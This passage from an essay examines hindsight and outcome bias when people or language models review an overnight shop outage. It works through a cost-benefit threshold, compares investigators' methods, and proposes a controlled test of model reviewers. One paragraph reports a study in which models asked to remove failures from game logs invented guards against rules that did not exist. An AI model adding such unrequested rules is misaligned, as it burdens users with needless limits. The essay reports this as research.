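benefit = 2 outages × 120 minutes = 240 outage minutes avoided

The rule is worth following only if an outage minute is more than 600 / 240 = 2.5 times as bad as a slow minute. That assumes every rollback prevents the outage. If only half of them do, the threshold rises to 5.

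For a single alert, the rule pays if

chance of an outage × 120 × r > 15

where r is how many times worse an outage minute is than a slow one. With a 5% chance, r has to be above 2.5. With the 35% from the full-log review, it has to be above only 0.36, so the rule would pay even if an outage were less harmful than a slow shop. Hindsight bias in the estimate thus makes the missing rule look like an obvious omission. The small sample leaves a lot of doubt too. At a rate of 1% the break-even value of r is 12.5, and at 17% it is about 0.7.

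US courts use the same reasoning for negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, someone who skips a precaution is liable if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. Kamin and Rachlinski used this formula to set their 10% threshold.

If a slow checkout loses a tenth of the orders and a failed one loses all of them, r is 10, and the shop should probably adopt the rule. But the engineer had no such rule to follow at 02:10. A rule to pause the deployment until the connections fall might work better, since it would cause little disruption on most nights and would have caught a leak.

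Models can also recommend rules for failures that never occurred. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs of a simple game in which every move was legal, and told them to remove the failures. When the logs contained a harmless pattern resembling a rule from other board games, the models added a guard against breaking that nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs, 11 of them with the same model. They added no such guard in 60 runs where the instruction did not presuppose a failure, or in another 60 where the prompt stated that the list of rules was complete.

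In a version with several rounds, Wang and colleagues excluded the invented guard by accepting only guards that fixed a confirmed failure. That filter would not be enough for the shop, because its outages were real. The shop would still need to count the 38 alerts that were not followed by an outage.

### Which methods carry over to a model

| Investigators' method | Use with a model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
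| Separating facts from analysis | As it stands | A program can fix the timeline before a model interprets it |
| Citing the record for each claim | As it stands | A program can check the time of every cited line |
| Sequential unmasking | In changed form | Separate sessions replace one examiner who waits for information |
| Asking whether peers would have done the same | In changed form | Logs show what other engineers did, and fresh copies add a little |
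| Dekker's reconstruction | In changed form | The model must be free to answer "unknown" |
| CAST | In changed form | Logs seldom cover managers' decisions, so people have to supply them |
| Explaining how things could have ended differently | In changed form | The model should search for harmless alerts as well as write reasons |
| Trying the decision again | In changed form | Developers can rerun an AI agent, but not a tired engineer |
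| Warning the reviewer about hindsight | Unreliable | The outcome stays in the input |
| Interviews | Fails for a model with only the log | The reasons are in people's heads |

Sequential unmasking also specifies the order in which to read the evidence. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with the data rather than a theory of what happened, and reading the more objective items first. In a session reviewing the shop's outage, the model would read measurements before chat messages, and the ticket last, after the outcome is revealed.

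Safety investigators call the question about peers the substitution test. Investigators using NHS England's *Being fair tool* ask whether staff with comparable experience would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, they go back to looking at the system. At Vietnam Airlines, peers make this judgment. The shop has better evidence than opinion, because its logs show that engineers continued after all 40 earlier alerts.

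Eighteen of 20 fresh copies making the same choice is weaker evidence, because they are all copies of one model and don't reproduce the fatigue of someone awake since the previous afternoon. Their task is also easier, because the log is tidy and the question directs them to the alert.

Accident investigators met a similar problem after US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines to geese in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. CBS News reported that pilots in Airbus simulators repeatedly returned to LaGuardia, but only by turning back immediately. It quoted the safety board as pointing out that this left no time to recognize the bird strike and decide what to do. Likewise, if a fresh copy would roll back at 02:10, that doesn't show that the engineer had time to work out that a rollback was necessary. A fresh copy's decision to continue is more persuasive, because it reached the same decision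 as the engineer under easier conditions.

Interviews in the Flight 1549 investigation also provided explanations that data on engine speeds and switch positions could not. The captain told the NTSB that returning to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. The first officer said he found the right checklist quickly because he had just finished training. Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, written for British railway investigators, likewise warns that only the person involved can answer some of its questions.

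Michael Conklin's *I knew it all along* gives warnings some support, describing an instruction to jurors as promising. Kamin and Rachlinski's failed instruction went beyond a warning by telling participants to think of other ways events could have gone, but unlike the neuropsychologists, they did not have to write any down.

### Where the procedure can fail

Someone has to decide where to cut the log, and knowing the outcome makes 02:10 look like the obvious place. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same weakness in medicine. A committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received can still be biased if it relies on a summary by a researcher who does know.

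The shop could avoid choosing the cut points by having a program cut the log at every alert and command. If there were ten of these before the failure, with 20 sessions for each, one review would take 200 sessions, plus those for the quiet nights. That is reasonable for an outage that could lead to someone losing their job, but excessive for a four-minute one. Testing only the decisions criticized in a draft review would take fewer sessions, but hindsight would again determine the cut points.

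As at Cali, the record doesn't show what people saw. The engineer may have read the alert or just silenced it without reading it. Undefined words such as "clear" make this worse. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* discusses doctors who use old records to rate how suspicious a patient's symptoms were. If the criteria are vague, a doctor who knows that the patient later had a cardiac event may rate the symptoms as highly suspicious. The shop could define a clear warning in advance, for example as one that precedes an outage at least a quarter of the time.

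A more serious objection is that masking can hide real negligence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that outcomes can be evidence of a decision's quality and that courts treat this evidence inconsistently. Suppose the engineer had skipped a required test at 01:50 and marked it as passed. A fresh copy might have no reason to doubt the false entry. Only the failure would lead an investigator to check the test server and find that the test never ran.

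The procedure should therefore let reviewers add findings after they learn the outcome, if the evidence for those findings dates from before the decision. Reviewers could then add the false entry, but not a conclusion drawn from the outcome itself, such as "the site went down, so the engineer must have been careless".

The substitution test can also hide negligence. If every engineer at the company skips a check they should run, comparing any one of them with their peers will find no fault. Reviewers should then stop singling out one person, but they still have to report that nobody runs the check.

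### A controlled test

Researchers could test whether the procedure works by giving models logs that are identical except for the ending. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with people in *Investigators are human too*. Their 212 participants, including 41 patient safety experts, read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation, in versions that differed only in the harm to the patient.

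The average rating of staff responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants chose 67 punitive recommendations after deaths and 42 after little or no harm. Among the experts, 10 chose at least one after a death and 6 after little or no harm, though numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Ratings of how avoidable the incident had been stayed close to 4 at every level of harm. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may have raised all of these ratings, but they could not check this because something had gone wrong in every version. A test on models should therefore also include logs that stop before the outcome.

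The test might use 60 private or newly written logs, each containing one decision. In 40 of them the decision is sound. In the other 20 the person is negligent, for example by switching off an alert against a written rule. Each log has three versions that are identical up to the decision:

- a bad ending, such as the outage at 02:40
- a harmless ending, in which the connections fall and the deployment finishes
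- no ending.

Models review the versions with bad and harmless endings using both an ordinary prompt and the combined procedure. They also judge the version with no ending as a single baseline condition, for five conditions in total. Ten sessions per condition give 60 × 5 × 10 = 3,000 reviews.

| Measure | Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of failure at the decision | Bad ending and no ending | Hindsight shift |
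| Rating of the decision | Bad and harmless endings | Outcome bias |
| Should-have findings and punitive recommendations | Bad and harmless endings | Outcome bias in the written review |
| Share of earlier harmless alerts in the timeline | Bad and harmless endings | Slanted selection of evidence |
| Negligent acts found | Ordinary prompt and procedure | Whether masking hides negligence |
| Correct mechanism found | Ordinary prompt and procedure, bad ending only | Any cost to diagnosis |

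The negligent cases are essential because a model that never criticizes anyone would show no outcome bias. Suppose that, when the engineer's decision was sound, ordinary reviews criticize the engineer in 70% of cases that ended badly and 10% of those that ended harmlessly. With the procedure, the figures are 20% and 15%, so the effect of the outcome falls from 60 percentage points to 5. If reviews using the procedure also find 88% of the negligent acts, compared with 90% for the ordinary prompt, the procedure is clearly better. If they find only 50%, the procedure reduces the unfairness of outcome bias but introduces another by excusing many negligent engineers.

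People who score the reviews could start from the trigger phrases in *BAIT*, but they should also count criticisms that contain none of them. They should see each sentence without the rest of the review, so that the outcome doesn't influence them too.

The logs should be full-length. Plaum and colleagues suspect that their short cases understated the bias, because a longer record gives reviewers more chances to find confirmation of a bad outcome. Researchers should also record how confident the model is in each session. In the homicide study, Hadjioannou and colleagues found that doctors became less sure of their plans when the ending was unexpected.

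Nakayashiki's experiment is the closest published precedent for the design. It assigned good and bad outcomes to the same decision and published the analysis plan before collecting data. Results should be reported separately for each model, because three of the 11 in that experiment never chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, while another did so 39% of the time. The effect was also about four times as large without a statement in the log that failures were independent of each other. Each test log should therefore include a statement of whether one failed deployment is evidence about the next. Otherwise the test would count a model's greater caution after an outage as bias, when it may be a reasonable inference.
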